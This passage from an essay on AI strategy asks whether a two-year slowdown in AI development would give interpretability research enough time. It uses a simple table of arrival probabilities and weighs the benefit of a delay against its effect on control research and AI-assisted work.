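In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to the outside evaluators, but having them would not by itself give researchers more time.

Suppose ambitious work needs ten years, and powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in each year of normal development. A real two-year delay to AI development would leave only eight years of normal development in those ten.

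| Chance of arrival per year | Chance of having ten years | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 78% |
| 10% | 35% | 43% |
| 30% | 3% | 6% |

The delay produces the largest gain in the middle row of this table. If powerful AI is likely to arrive soon, the delay doubles the chance of finishing, but that chance remains small. If powerful AI is likely to arrive late, researchers would probably have had enough time without the delay.

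Amodei made a similar argument in 2025, when he suggested that democracies could use part of a lead over China to let interpretability catch up. He thought a lead of one or two years could decide whether his MRI for AI worked by the time it was needed. That seems plausible for a diagnostic tool that is nearly ready. It seems less plausible for proof-grade understanding, because nobody has shown that the remaining work would take years rather than decades.

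A delay would also help the alternatives. Control researchers could test safeguards more thoroughly and fix the weaknesses they found before companies deployed the next model. B might therefore rise along with P, and the balance between them might not change much.

If a slowdown stopped companies from training more capable models but let them keep using existing ones for safety research, ambitious interpretability researchers would gain both time and help from AI. If it also stopped companies from running their best models, the researchers would gain time but lose much of the AI labour that the optimistic ten-year estimate relies on.
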